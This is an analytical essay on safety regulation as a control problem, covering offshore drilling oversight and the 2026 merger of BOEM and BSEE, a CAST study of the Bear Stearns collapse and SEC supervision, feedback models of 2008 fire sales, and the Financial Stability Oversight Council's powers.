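MMS's own regional offices offer a useful comparison, because they worked under the same laws and had the same double mission. The inspector general's figures show how differently they supervised the industry:

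| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Production facilities per inspector | About 55 | About 5 |
| Share of inspections that were unannounced, 2009 | Under 3 percent | 92 percent |

The Pacific office inspected more thoroughly despite the agency's conflicting goals, but this gives only limited support to the argument about resources. MMS had sold no new leases off California since 1984, so the Pacific office had much less revenue to promote. Some of the difference in unannounced visits also came from Coast Guard security rules that required advance notice at certain Gulf facilities. The table shows that a double mission does not always produce weak inspection, but not how much the revenue goal mattered in the Gulf.

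Norway is stronger evidence for the rival view. After the Alexander Kielland platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, Norway began to set broad safety goals and make companies show how they would meet them. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate ran this respected safety regime while also managing the country's oil resources until 2004, when Norway created a separate safety authority. However, the directorate answered to a different ministry for each role, and the tax authorities collected most of the oil revenue, so it faced weaker pressures than MMS did.

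Britain separated the roles sooner, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The government moved offshore safety from its energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces generally. Each operator there must submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified and controlled the major hazards, and the regulator must accept it before work can begin. Britain and the United States both charge companies for supervision, much as the FDA charges drug companies, so independence from the industry does not necessarily require tax funding.

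The Commission wanted the United States to adopt something like the safety case. Leveson disagreed, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She cited the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which blamed the aircraft's safety case for a culture of "paper safety". A regulator can have the same problem if it accepts the company's argument without enough experts to challenge it.

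According to the Commission, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters between 2004 and 2009, per hour worked, even though many of the same companies worked in both places. But by Leveson's own distinction, worker deaths are a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. A well on Norway's Gullfaks C platform came close to a serious blowout in May 2010, a month after Macondo. The Gulf also had many more facilities than the North Sea, so copying the European approach would have taken a much larger staff.

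The two explanations are also connected. Congress and successive administrations wanted the revenue and also set the agency's budget. A legislature that values production has little reason to pay for inspectors who will slow it down. The Commission blamed industry, Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger oversight, which suggests that conflicting goals above MMS helped cause its shortage of resources.

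### The 2026 merger

In April 2026 the Trump administration announced it would combine BOEM and BSEE. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Three years earlier, Interior had given BSEE responsibility for offshore wind safety, partly to separate the two bureaus' roles more clearly (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon*).

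The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, does not fully recreate MMS, because the revenue office stays separate. It keeps existing safety regulations in force and argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. It also claims that reviews of Deepwater Horizon found its root causes mainly in the companies' operations and not in how MMS was organized. The companies made the immediate mistakes, but the order leaves out the Commission's finding that the government had also failed to provide the oversight needed to prevent them.

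Better coordination is a legitimate aim. The offshore industry's association told the Associated Press that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays. But having a single bureau does not by itself prevent them. In 2010, before the leasing and safety staff separated, one operator asked the New Orleans district for permission to depart from the drilling rules. The district told it to wait, and the operator then called the Houma district, which agreed. New Orleans still refused, but the operator went ahead anyway, and the agency shut down the facility the next day, according to Interior's inspector general.

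Under the new order, a single director has authority over leasing, permits, inspections and enforcement, and must also advance the administration's priorities for energy production. The head of the bureau now makes the tradeoff between production and safety, which used to fall to the assistant secretary, one level up. The order gives the director nine months to finalize the new structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety. The number of bureaus will matter less than whether that structure lets a safety official stop a project over the objections of the leasing staff.

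Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that Interior's 2027 budget would cut the new agency's staff, funding and oil-spill research while the agency handles a large expansion of leasing and the country's first offshore mining industry. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger was removing the barrier between development and safety oversight.

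The agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was due to leave at the start of September for Halliburton, the company that cemented the Macondo well (Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His successor will have to report to the secretary by July 2027 on what the agency has done to expand and modernize inspections.

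## Supervising a single firm: the control analysis of Bear Stearns

An investment bank runs on borrowed money that lenders can withdraw, so its condition depends partly on what others think of it, unlike the result of a blowout preventer test on an offshore rig. Bear Stearns was the fifth-largest investment bank in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns* (2008). On 3 March 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, inspected Bear's cash reserve and found no significant problems. Ten days later Bear told the SEC that it would be unable to operate normally the next day.

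*Engineering Financial Safety* (Spencer, 2012), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, used CAST to study the collapse of Bear Stearns. The bank had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities, which entitle their owners to part of the payments on a pool of home loans. These securities lost value as house prices fell and more borrowers defaulted. Spencer chose this case because Bear's former executives had compared the collapse to an act of God when they testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress created to investigate the crisis. She thought this was a dangerous excuse for the failure of a system that people had built and run.

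### The balance sheet as the controlled process

CAST needs a process to control, which in most studies is something physical, such as a well or a water supply. Spencer used the bank's balance sheet, which lists what the bank owns and what it owes:

$$\text{Assets} = \text{Liabilities} + \text{Equity}$$

Equity is what would be left for the shareholders if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. Spencer writes that assets equal liabilities plus equity on the balance sheets of both solvent and insolvent banks, because accountants define equity as assets minus liabilities. A bank that owes more than it owns has negative equity. To stay solvent, the bank has to keep its equity positive.

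Spencer identified four hazards and derived a safety constraint from each:

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The bank cannot pay its debts, because it cannot turn its assets into cash | The bank must be able to pay debts as they come due |
| The bank owes more than it owns | The bank must stay solvent |
| The market cannot tell what a financial product is worth | Market participants must be able to value the products they trade |
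| The market cannot tell whether the bank is creditworthy | Market participants must be able to judge the bank's creditworthiness |

A homeowner can face either of the first two hazards. One homeowner may have no cash this month and miss a mortgage payment on a house worth far more than the loan, while another may make every payment on a house now worth less than the loan.

The first constraint is deliberately modest. A bank that could repay all its debts at any moment would be very safe, but it would have to keep its money in cash instead of investing it, so it could hardly make a profit. Like the FDA, a bank supervisor can cause harm by being too strict as well as too lenient.

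Bear had little room for losses. Its assets were about 33 times its equity, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). At that ratio, a drop of about 3 percent in asset value wipes out the equity.

### The market revealed the trouble and supplied the money

Spencer's main finding is that Bear's employees could not change the balance sheet by themselves. To sell a security they needed a buyer, and to borrow they needed a lender. In control terms, the market was Bear's actuator, the part that carries out a controller's decisions. It was also the sensor, because Bear judged the health of its balance sheet from prices, credit ratings and lenders' terms.

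This made correction difficult when Bear needed it most, because fewer firms wanted to lend to it or trade with it once the market knew it was in trouble. A heating system would have the same problem if its furnace shut down whenever the thermometer showed that the house was cold.

A hypothetical bank shows how quickly this can happen. It has \$20 billion in cash and \$80 billion in mortgage securities, funded by \$70 billion in overnight loans, \$27 billion in long-term debt and \$3 billion in equity, so its leverage is about the same as Bear's. If half the overnight lenders ask for their money back, the bank needs \$35 billion. It uses all its cash and has to raise another \$15 billion by selling securities. If a hurried sale brings only 80 percent of their value, it must sell \$18.75 billion worth and loses \$3.75 billion, which is more than its equity. The withdrawals have made a solvent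 bank insolvent, so a lender who can foresee this has good reason to leave first.

Bear's difficulties began in the summer of 2007, when two hedge funds it managed collapsed after losing money on mortgages. In October, Federated Investors stopped lending to Bear without collateral. Bear came to rely more on repurchase agreements, or repos, in which it sold a security for cash and promised to buy it back, usually the next day, so that the security was in effect collateral for a short loan. Bear assumed that lenders would keep accepting the same securities as long as those securities were sound.

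Spencer's chronology and the inspector general's liquidity figures show how fast that assumption failed:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2007 | Bear has \$7.6 billion in its liquidity pool, the cash and similar assets it keeps for emergencies |
| 30 January 2008 | Bear reports an accounting error that had overstated its liquidity by \$5 billion; the SEC demands daily reports |
| Early March | The pool reaches \$21 billion |
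| Monday, 10 March | Moody's downgrades 15 mortgage securities that Bear had issued; the pool stands at \$18 billion |
| 11 March | The investment bank Goldman Sachs declines to take part in a routine \$5 million trade involving Bear |
| 12 March | The media report Goldman's refusal; Bear pays out \$1.1 billion to trading partners who demand more collateral |
| 13 March | Bear tells the SEC that it cannot operate normally the next day |
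| 16 March | JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear for \$2 a share, with support from the Federal Reserve |

Goldman agreed to the trade a day later for a higher fee, but its refusal was already in the news. Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, testified that on Thursday evening SEC staff told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that Bear did not have enough money to meet its obligations. Because Bear could not borrow directly from the New York Fed, the New York Fed made an emergency loan of \$12.9 billion through JPMorgan. The loan did not stop the run. JPMorgan later raised its offer for Bear to \$10 a share.

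On Tuesday of that week, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would start lending to investment banks at the end of March. For Bear, this was a mistimed control action. Commercial banks could already borrow from the Federal Reserve, and federal insurance gave their depositors less reason to run. Spencer thinks that similar protection before 11 March might have kept Bear further from bankruptcy. Such protection makes bad news less likely to cause a loss of funding, but it also lets a bank take more risk at public expense, so it needs stricter supervision.

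### Rumor or real weakness

Spencer contrasts a bank with a dam, because a healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it is unsafe, while believing a dam is cracked cannot break it. HousingWire's *Former Bear Stearns staffers tell crisis panel rumors brought down firm* reports that Samuel Molinaro, Bear's former chief financial officer, told the Inquiry Commission that the bank had been expecting to report a quarterly profit when false rumors about its liquidity began to circulate that Monday.

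The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, also described the collapse as a crisis of confidence. Lenders turned Bear away even when it offered high-quality securities worth more than the loan. Doubts about the collateral alone do not easily explain this, but a lender might still have wanted to avoid the trouble of selling the collateral if Bear went bankrupt.

The inspector general thought it entirely possible that lenders had become unwilling to fund Bear because it had too little capital, the part of a bank's funding, mostly equity, that can absorb losses. By March, investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on a ten-year Bear bond than on US government debt, up from 3.62 points when Bear issued the bond a short time earlier. Bear's mortgage losses and high leverage were real, so the market's feedback was at least partly accurate. Rumors probably determined when Bear failed, but having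 so little equity made it more vulnerable to them.

A lender of last resort can save a sound bank from a panic, but a weak bank needs more capital or fewer risky assets before the panic starts. If bad news takes away a firm's means of correcting its problems, as Spencer found, somebody has to act while the firm can still borrow. The SEC had a chance to do this because it received private information about Bear for more than two years.

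### What the SEC knew before the market did

Spencer focused more on the rules for banks than on how officials applied them. The inspector general's audit supplies much of the missing detail about supervision. In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary program for supervising large investment banks as whole companies, including parts it had not previously regulated. Banks that joined could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their trading businesses needed. Joining also helped them avoid restrictions in Europe, where regulators wanted someone to supervise the whole company.

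Bear met the program's requirements throughout. It needed capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts supposedly safe assets at less than their full value, so a bank whose equity was only about 3 percent of its total assets could pass. The program set no limit on leverage, but it did not simply abolish a universal limit, because an older SEC rule had let securities firms either limit their debt to 15 times their capital or meet a different test.

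Bear also had to keep at least \$5 billion in its liquidity pool. The SEC designed this requirement so that a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans, but the agency assumed that lenders would still accept good collateral. By early March Bear had more than four times the required amount, but the pool ran out within days because secured lenders withdrew too. Erik Sirri, who headed the SEC division in charge of the program, later said that no such pool could withstand a run (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why*, 2009).

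The staff seem to have measured the liquidity pool carefully. The SEC's internal memo *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007) describes a pool that consisted mainly of money market funds and left out cash that the parent company could not take from its regulated subsidiaries. The memo is dated 4 March 2007, a Sunday, so the year may be a misprint and the memo may concern the inspection of March 2008. The inspectors could have measured the pool correctly and still missed the danger, because the liquidity requirement assumed a different kind of crisis from the one that happened.

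Bear had been more realistic than its regulator. In November 2006 it began arranging secured loans that lenders committed to in advance, and it developed a 60-day test that did not assume secured funding would always be available. These measures helped it through the summer of 2007 but were not enough in March 2008. Bear had been preparing for this kind of crisis for more than a year, which undermines the comparison to an act of God.

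The SEC had other warnings:

- Bear's mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own internal limits.
- Its risk managers were short of staff and knew more about exotic derivatives than about mortgages, the bank's main business. They also sat with the traders whose risks they were supposed to check.
- Bear still had not finished reviewing its mortgage models when it collapsed.

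In an internal report from March 2007, quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the SEC noted that Bear's mortgage assets were deteriorating faster and more severely than Bear's stress models had predicted. The SEC did not make Bear reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who served as the inspector general's outside expert, found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. The international standards behind the program allowed supervisors to ask for more capital than the minimum, but SEC staff acted as though they had no mandate to do so while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

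SEC staff replied that Bear's risk scenarios were in line with industry practice and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline. This is a fair defense of their forecasts, but it does not explain why they left known problems unresolved. The SEC admitted Bear to the program in November 2005 before finishing its inspection. In 2007 it moved responsibility for inspections to a different office. The new office assumed the old one would still follow up on the earlier findings, while the old office thought its responsibility had ended. Couturier had warned of this danger when duties are shared, and it can occur within a single agency, as it did here.

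In an SEC statement ending the program in September 2008, Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the inspector general's findings mostly resulted from the SEC's lack of legal authority over the banks. The banks' freedom to leave may explain why staff were reluctant to demand more capital, although a bank that left would have put its European business at risk. That freedom does not explain an unfinished inspection or a finding that neither office followed up. The inspector general did not claim that these deficiencies caused the collapse, because the audit was not designed to determine the cause.

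### What the regulators did and believed

Spencer treats the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury as one controller. Most of the unsafe control actions she attributes to them are omissions. They let the separation between commercial and investment banks erode without giving either kind suitable new protections. They allowed regulated and unregulated firms to become closely connected, and were slow to update the rules for investment banks' balance sheets. She also blames them for promoting housing policies that led to unsafe mortgages.

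Behind these actions she finds four mistaken beliefs:

1. Financial firms would regulate themselves in order to stay competitive.
2. If a lightly regulated firm failed, only its own investors would suffer.
3. Banks had created mortgage securities safely and described their risks accurately.
4. The failure of one institution would not affect the whole financial system.

Spencer infers these beliefs from what the regulators did, not from interviews or internal documents. The fourth belief is hard to attribute to all the regulators. The SEC wrote in its description of its program that weakness in one firm might endanger the broader financial system. Spencer herself takes the rescue as evidence that officials knew how much damage one failure could do but had made no specific plans for it. If so, their process model was better than her table suggests, and the control action they failed to take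 was preparing for such a failure.

Combining the regulators also hides a coordination problem. According to Kyle, the SEC's liquidity test made sense if the Federal Reserve would always lend against good collateral. But the Federal Reserve normally lent to commercial banks, so the SEC had based its safety requirement on an action that another controller had not promised to take. In July 2008, four months after Bear's collapse, the two agencies agreed on how to share information and coordinate.

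Spencer also criticizes the regulators for relying on credit rating agencies that the issuers of securities paid. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business, which Congress first regulated in 2006. In her terms, the companies under control were paying for one of the sensors. An agency that gives harsh ratings may lose customers, so it has a reason to be generous. Changing who pays would not have been enough, because even an agency with no conflict of interest needs good data, and disclosure rules did not require issuers to publish data on individual loans.

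### Seven causes and five remedies

Spencer lists seven systemic causes:

1. Bear's decision makers trusted the market not to change its behavior and had no plan for a sudden change.
2. They thought that holding different products within one market made the bank safe.
3. Employees got credit for gains but were not held accountable for losses.
4. Financial regulation was complicated and fragmented.
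5. Regulators concentrated on whether balance sheets looked healthy instead of on the safety of the market.
6. They did not ensure that investors had an unbiased source of credit ratings.
7. They did not distinguish the health of individual banks from that of the economy.

Her most specific recommendation is that regulators examine how a bank combines short-term and long-term funding, and require it to plan for losing any one type of funding, whatever the reason. This addresses the false assumption in the SEC's liquidity test. She also wants banks to map their own control structures regularly and look for weaknesses. She recommends that regulators invest in understanding how complex the financial system has become, and that they make sure pay reflects losses as well as gains, or else limit pay across the industry.

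Finally, she recommends a single oversight body for the financial sector. Congress had instead chosen a council of existing regulators in 2010, two years before her thesis. A single body could have settled whether the Federal Reserve would lend to investment banks, but merging agencies does not guarantee that their staff will cooperate, as the lost inspection findings at the SEC show. Britain had a single financial regulator during the crisis and still had to rescue several banks.

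### What CAST added to the official inquiry

The Inquiry Commission blamed Bear's collapse on its risky mortgage assets, reliance on short-term funding and high leverage, which it attributed to weak management and a pay system that rewarded short-term gains. It also found the SEC's supervision inadequate. Spencer objects that the chapter on Bear reads like a news story and focuses on villains. The chapter reports, for example, that Warren Spector, the co-president responsible for the failed hedge funds, received more than \$98 million and that Bear never asked him to return any of it. She argues that such details do little to explain why the pay system existed or how it affected the bank.

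Spencer's control structure offers a partial explanation. Traders could claim credit for a gain as soon as it appeared on the balance sheet, but discipline for a loss had to pass from shareholders through the executive committee, the chief executive and the head of the business unit before it reached the trader. This is more useful than blaming greed, but Spencer did not study Bear's pay schemes in detail, and she had to assume a simple structure for its business units. The research she cites is also mixed. One study found that top executives still made a net gain over 2000–2008. Another found little evidence that tying chief executives' pay to the share price affected how their firms performed in the crisis.

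Spencer thinks the causes the Commission identified are hard to turn into recommendations, but one of them, high leverage, suggests an obvious recommendation. The inspector general had already recommended in 2008 that the SEC reconsider leverage limits. Spencer discusses leverage in her detailed analysis but doesn't include it in her seven causes, although it explains why a fairly small loss could destroy the bank.

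She also presents CAST as more objective than the Commission's approach, but still had to choose the controlled process, decide which agencies to combine and judge which flaws mattered most. Another analyst might have treated the SEC and the Federal Reserve separately and ranked their conflicting assumptions about emergency lending as the most important flaw.

Spencer worked from public sources and claims no new facts. She says that most sensible points about Bear had already been made. Her main contribution is the idea that the market was both sensor and actuator, which explains why Bear's mortgage exposure, short-term funding and leverage were so dangerous in combination. She acknowledges that an analyst with the Commission's access could have done better. Such an analyst could have asked SEC staff why their liquidity test still assumed that secured loans would be available when Bear had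 been preparing since 2006 in case they were not.

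## How losses spread between firms: feedback models of the 2008 crisis

When a bank like Bear Stearns sells securities to raise cash, it can lower the value of the same securities on other banks' balance sheets. A supervisor who inspects one bank at a time may find that each follows the rules but miss the danger in how they react to one another. Spencer takes this distinction between reliable components and a safe system from Leveson.

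Adelson and Gluck (2019) estimate the losses on US home loans from 2007 through 2016 at about \$1 trillion. Investors in mortgage securities without backing from the federal mortgage agencies bore most of this, and taxpayers bore a smaller part. These are losses on the loans themselves. Banks can also lose money on sound assets when other banks are selling them in a hurry, which economists call a fire sale.

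### One bank's caution is another bank's loss

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 4. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 25, which is the highest its risk managers allow. Prices then fall by 1 percent. The assets are now worth 99 and the equity is down to 3, so leverage has risen to 33. With equity of 3, the bank may hold only 75 in assets, so the loss of 1 forces it to sell 24 and use the money to repay debt.

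The same calculation works for any leverage $\lambda$. A bank with equity $E$ starts with assets of $\lambda E$. After a loss of $\ell$, it has $\lambda E - \ell$ but may hold only $\lambda(E - \ell)$. It has to sell the difference:

$$\text{sales} = \ell\,(\lambda - 1)$$

With leverage of 10, the bank would have to sell only 9 for each 1 it lost.

An inspector who visited before the price fall and again after the sale would find leverage of 25 both times. But the sale has lowered the price for every other bank that owns the same assets, and those banks have their own limits. The firms that know the assets best would normally buy them, but they often own a lot of them already and have to sell too.

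Whether the selling dies out depends on how easily the market absorbs it. Imagine that all the banks have leverage $\lambda$ and own the same asset, and that its price falls by $\beta$ percent whenever they sell 1 percent of their holdings. A price fall of 1 percent makes them sell about $\lambda - 1$ percent of their holdings, so the next fall is about

$$g = \beta(\lambda - 1)$$

percent. If $g$ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the price eventually falls by $1/(1-g)$ times the original drop. If $g$ is above 1, each round is larger. Suppose that selling a tenth of the banks' holdings would lower the price by half a percent, which makes $\beta$ equal to 0.05. With leverage of 10, $g$ is 0.45 and the selling fades. With leverage of 25, $g$ is 1.2 and it gets worse.

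The bank in the example could avoid selling assets by raising 0.96 of new equity to repay debt, which would bring its leverage to 99/3.96, or 25. That is far less than the 24 of assets it would otherwise have to sell, but few investors want to buy shares in a bank during a panic. It would have been easier to start with more equity. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 5 would have leverage of 99/4 after the price fall, just under the limit, and would not have to sell. This only works if its managers and regulators let it use the extra equity. If they insist that it return to its starting leverage of 20, it has to sell 19 of assets.

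### A diagram from chemical engineering

Bookstaber, Glasserman and colleagues (2015) wrote *Process Systems Engineering as a Modeling Paradigm for Analyzing Systemic Risk* for the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury. The paper applies a method used in chemical plants to the spread of losses between firms. It focuses on actions that are "locally stabilizing but globally destabilizing". In a bank run, for example, withdrawing money is prudent for each depositor but ruins the bank if they all do it. Hedge funds and securities dealers can react to one another in much the same way.

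They use a signed directed graph, a diagram in which each point is a quantity and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. An arrow is positive if the two quantities move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if the product of its arrows' signs is positive, and balancing if the product is negative.

Bookstaber and colleagues first illustrate this with a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat, so both arrows are positive and the tank could explode. A controller prevents this by adjusting the flow of coolant when the temperature departs from its target.

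They then draw a graph for a bank that also deals in securities. Its finance desk borrows cash from money market funds and other lenders, using securities as collateral. Its prime broker lends some of this cash to a hedge fund, and its trading desk buys whatever the hedge fund wants to sell. The graph shows what happens inside the bank, including how each part responds when prices or funding change. The usual network models of finance show which firms owe money to which, but treat each firm as a single point.

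Only two of the graph's 14 loops are balancing. These two are the leverage limits of the hedge fund and the trading desk, the controls that a risk manager would check. Both limits are also part of reinforcing loops that run through the market price, so a control that works as intended can still help spread a loss. A computer can find all the loops automatically, which would be nearly impossible by hand with many banks, funds and products.

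### Once around a loop

One of the 14 loops passes through both the hedge fund and the trading desk. The hedge fund has \$5 billion of assets and \$1 billion of equity, so its leverage is 5. If the price falls by 1 percent, it loses \$50 million and has to sell four times as much, \$200 million. It uses the money to repay 5 percent of its \$4 billion loan. Bookstaber and colleagues follow the effects around the loop:

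| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Market price | Falls 1 percent |
| Hedge fund's leverage | Rises 4.2 percent |
| Hedge fund's loan | Falls 5 percent |
| Hedge fund's holdings | Fall 5 percent |
| Trading desk's holdings | Rise 5 percent |
| Trading desk's leverage | Rises 5.3 percent |
| Market price, in a calm market | Falls another 0.53 percent |
| Market price, in a crisis | Falls another 10.53 percent |

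The trading desk buys what the hedge fund sells, which pushes the desk above its own leverage limit, so it sells into the market. The calm market and the crisis differ only in how far the price then falls. For each 1 percent rise in the desk's leverage, the researchers assume that the price falls by 0.1 percent in a calm market and by 2 percent in a crisis. The loop starts to amplify once this fall exceeds about 0.19 percent.

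Bookstaber and colleagues say the calm market stabilizes the price, but the loop still pushes it down. If each round's fall is 53 percent of the previous one, the original 1 percent fall eventually grows to a total of about 2.1 percent.

They also simplify the trade between the fund and the desk. The desk holds three times as much as the fund, so buying \$200 million of securities would increase its holdings by about 1.3 percent, not 5 percent. With this corrected, the loop returns a fall of about 0.14 percent in the calm market and 2.7 percent in the crisis. The fall still fades in the calm market and grows in the crisis, but it grows much less than the published figure suggests.

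The researchers chose all these values for illustration and do not claim that they match a real market. The example shows how the same loop can be harmless one month and dangerous the next, but not how close any actual market is to that change. Measuring that would require estimating the price response during a crisis, and there are few comparable episodes to learn from.

Other loops in the graph run through the bank's lenders. When the price falls, the collateral loses value, so the money market funds lend less to the finance desk. The finance desk then has less funding to pass on to the hedge fund and the trading desk, which sell securities and lower the price again. Fire sales and funding runs can therefore trigger each other.

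Bookstaber and colleagues think the many reinforcing loops explain why the financial system keeps having crises. The graph alone cannot support that, because the same loops are present in the calm years between crises. They acknowledge that the graph's signs show the direction of each effect but not its strength, and that several effects may compete at the same point.

Another weakness of the comparison with a chemical plant is that traders, unlike coolant valves, have interests of their own and may sell early because they expect others to sell. *Process Systems Engineering Beyond Chemical Plants* (2016), a conference abstract on the same method, names self-interest and limited understanding as the biggest challenges in applying it to people and institutions.

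### What economists had already explained

Economists had described most of these loops before the engineers drew them, and Bookstaber and colleagues cite the economists' work on bank runs, fire sales and leverage cycles. Oet and Pavlov (2014), in *Feedback Mechanisms in the Financial System*, review this literature back to Irving Fisher's 1933 account of the Great Depression. In his theory of debt deflation, heavily indebted firms go bankrupt after a small shock, and investment and prices fall. The remaining firms then owe more in real terms, so more of them fail. In 1996 Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist coined the term "financial accelerator" for the way such shocks grow as they pass through the economy.

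Network models had explained how lending between banks affects contagion, which the graph of a single bank does not. In a 2010 model by Gai and Kapadia, banks lend to one another and own assets that are hard to sell. More lending between banks makes contagion less frequent, because more banks share each loss, but contagion reaches further when it does occur. Oet and Pavlov note that this model includes losses from falling asset values as well as from other banks' defaults. Bookstaber and colleagues cite it among the models that cannot represent responses to information. That criticism seems too broad if it means that such models ignore market prices.

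Economists also distinguish losses amplified through balance sheets, as in the fire-sale example, from losses amplified by uncertainty. If lenders know that some banks hold bad mortgages but not which ones, they may stop lending to all of them. The hazards Spencer identified for Bear Stearns included this kind of uncertainty. In the graph by Bookstaber and colleagues, a loss of confidence can start a funding run, but the graph doesn't show what causes that loss.

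The economic literature had gaps too. Many of its models of contagion appeared only after the crisis had begun, and in December 2010 the European Central Bank still thought that risk models did not adequately capture how such crises develop. The engineers mainly added a systematic way to search for feedback loops, including those inside a firm, rather than an explanation of why fire sales happen.

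### Could anyone have predicted Countrywide's failure?

The fire-sale example starts with a fall in prices, but in the mortgage market a reinforcing loop had been pushing prices up for years. The Philadelphia Fed's *Brewing Bubbles* describes how strong demand for homes raises prices and rising prices increase demand. Changes in mortgage lending can strengthen a boom once it has started, though economists do not fully understand why booms begin. US home prices rose for about a decade from the mid-1990s and fell from 2007 to 2011.

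Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, depended on that boom. By January 2008, its many subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had made its prospects bleak, and Bank of America agreed to buy it for about \$4.1 billion. In the MIT master's thesis *Forecasting failure*, Friedl (2016) argues that an analyst could have predicted the company's failure in 2007–2008.

Friedl used public data to value individual mortgage securities, comparing standard pricing models with a simple one of his own that used the actual default rates of the time. He combined the results with a system dynamics model and a map of how the parties involved depended on one another. He blames the housing crisis on low lending standards and fluctuations in the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

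Friedl's use of default rates from the time is a strength, because later figures would have given the model an unfair advantage. But he wrote eight years after the sale and already knew which company had failed and which kind of asset had ruined it. That knowledge can influence what a researcher includes in a model even when all the data are from the time. A prediction made in late 2007 also would not have been very early, since Bear Stearns' mortgage funds had collapsed that summer.

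Studying one failed company also cannot show how often a method would raise a false alarm. Suppose 5 of 100 lenders will fail, and a model flags all 5 along with 15 that will survive. Three quarters of its warnings are wrong, but a researcher who applied it only to one of the five failures would think it had worked perfectly. A fair test would fix the model in advance and apply it to many lenders, including survivors, using only the data available on a given date.

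Friedl therefore did not demonstrate a working forecast, although he claims to have shown that the failure was predictable. His thesis supports the weaker claim that public data from the time were consistent with serious trouble at Countrywide. *On modeling some essential dynamics of the subprime mortgage crisis*, another system dynamics study, has the more modest aim of developing intuition about how large the effects of measures such as an economic stimulus would be and how long they would take. Its model connects banks, housing and the wider economy, and it uses simulated data.

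### Which of these studies follow Leveson

Only Spencer's study of Bear Stearns belongs to Leveson's school. The others share some of its ideas about feedback and control, but they use different methods:

| Study | Method | Connection to Leveson |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | CAST | Leveson supervised it |
| Bookstaber and colleagues | Signed directed graphs | Shared roots in control engineering; the paper cites none of her work |
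| Friedl | System dynamics and pricing models | Also from MIT, but under a different supervisor |
| Ilin | Simulation of many individual participants | Also describes its approach as systems-theoretic |

Ilin's doctoral thesis, *An evolutionary theory of systemic risk and its mitigation* (2014), simulates the collapse of Iceland's financial system and compares the results with data from 2003 to 2008. Ilin found that the danger may come largely from participants who follow similar strategies and are exposed to the same losses. This fits the fire-sale example, in which the banks all have to sell because they own the same asset. Ilin recommends that authorities get prompt data on firms' behavior so they can intervene before the feedback takes hold.

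Such data would help a supervisor see a loop forming, but somebody also has to be responsible for stopping it. Leveson's method differs most from the graph by Bookstaber and colleagues on this point, because the graph has no regulator in it. An analyst could use the graph to discover that a hedge fund's leverage limit helps to spread losses, but with CAST the analyst would also have to ask which authority could have changed that limit, what it knew about the other firms, and why it did not act.

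## A council to control systemic risk: the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Before 2008, no US authority had the job of dealing with losses that spread from one kind of financial firm to another. The SEC supervised Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve supervised bank holding companies, and the states supervised insurers. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress kept most of these regulators and placed a committee above them, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council's account of its duties in the Federal Register (2026) lists three purposes: to identify risks to the country's financial stability, to stop investors from expecting government rescues, and to respond to emerging threats.

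The council fits Leveson's definition of a controller, but nobody seems to have published a STAMP study of it, so any account of its control flaws is an interpretation of its legal powers and record.

### Ten votes and one veto

The Treasury Secretary chairs the council. The other voting members are an insurance expert appointed by the President and the heads of eight federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Three state regulators and the directors of two Treasury offices take part without a vote.

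The council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. It can do this if the firm's distress, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two thirds of the voting members in office must agree, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. One of those votes must be the Treasury Secretary's, so the Secretary can block any designation.

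| What the council can do | Who has to carry it out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a nonbank firm | The Federal Reserve, which sets standards for the firm and supervises it | The voting rule, and the firm's right to sue |
| Recommend stricter rules for an activity | The agency that regulates the activity | The agency can refuse |
| Request data and analysis | Other regulators and the council's research office | They may not collect the data |
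| Publish warnings in its annual report | Congress, regulators and investors | Nobody has to act on them |

The council can also designate payment and clearing systems for extra regulation, but it cannot write rules for hedge funds, inspect a bank or lend money in a panic. In control terms, its actuators are other controllers. Several of them vote on its decisions, so the chair of the SEC, for instance, helps decide whether the council will criticize the SEC.

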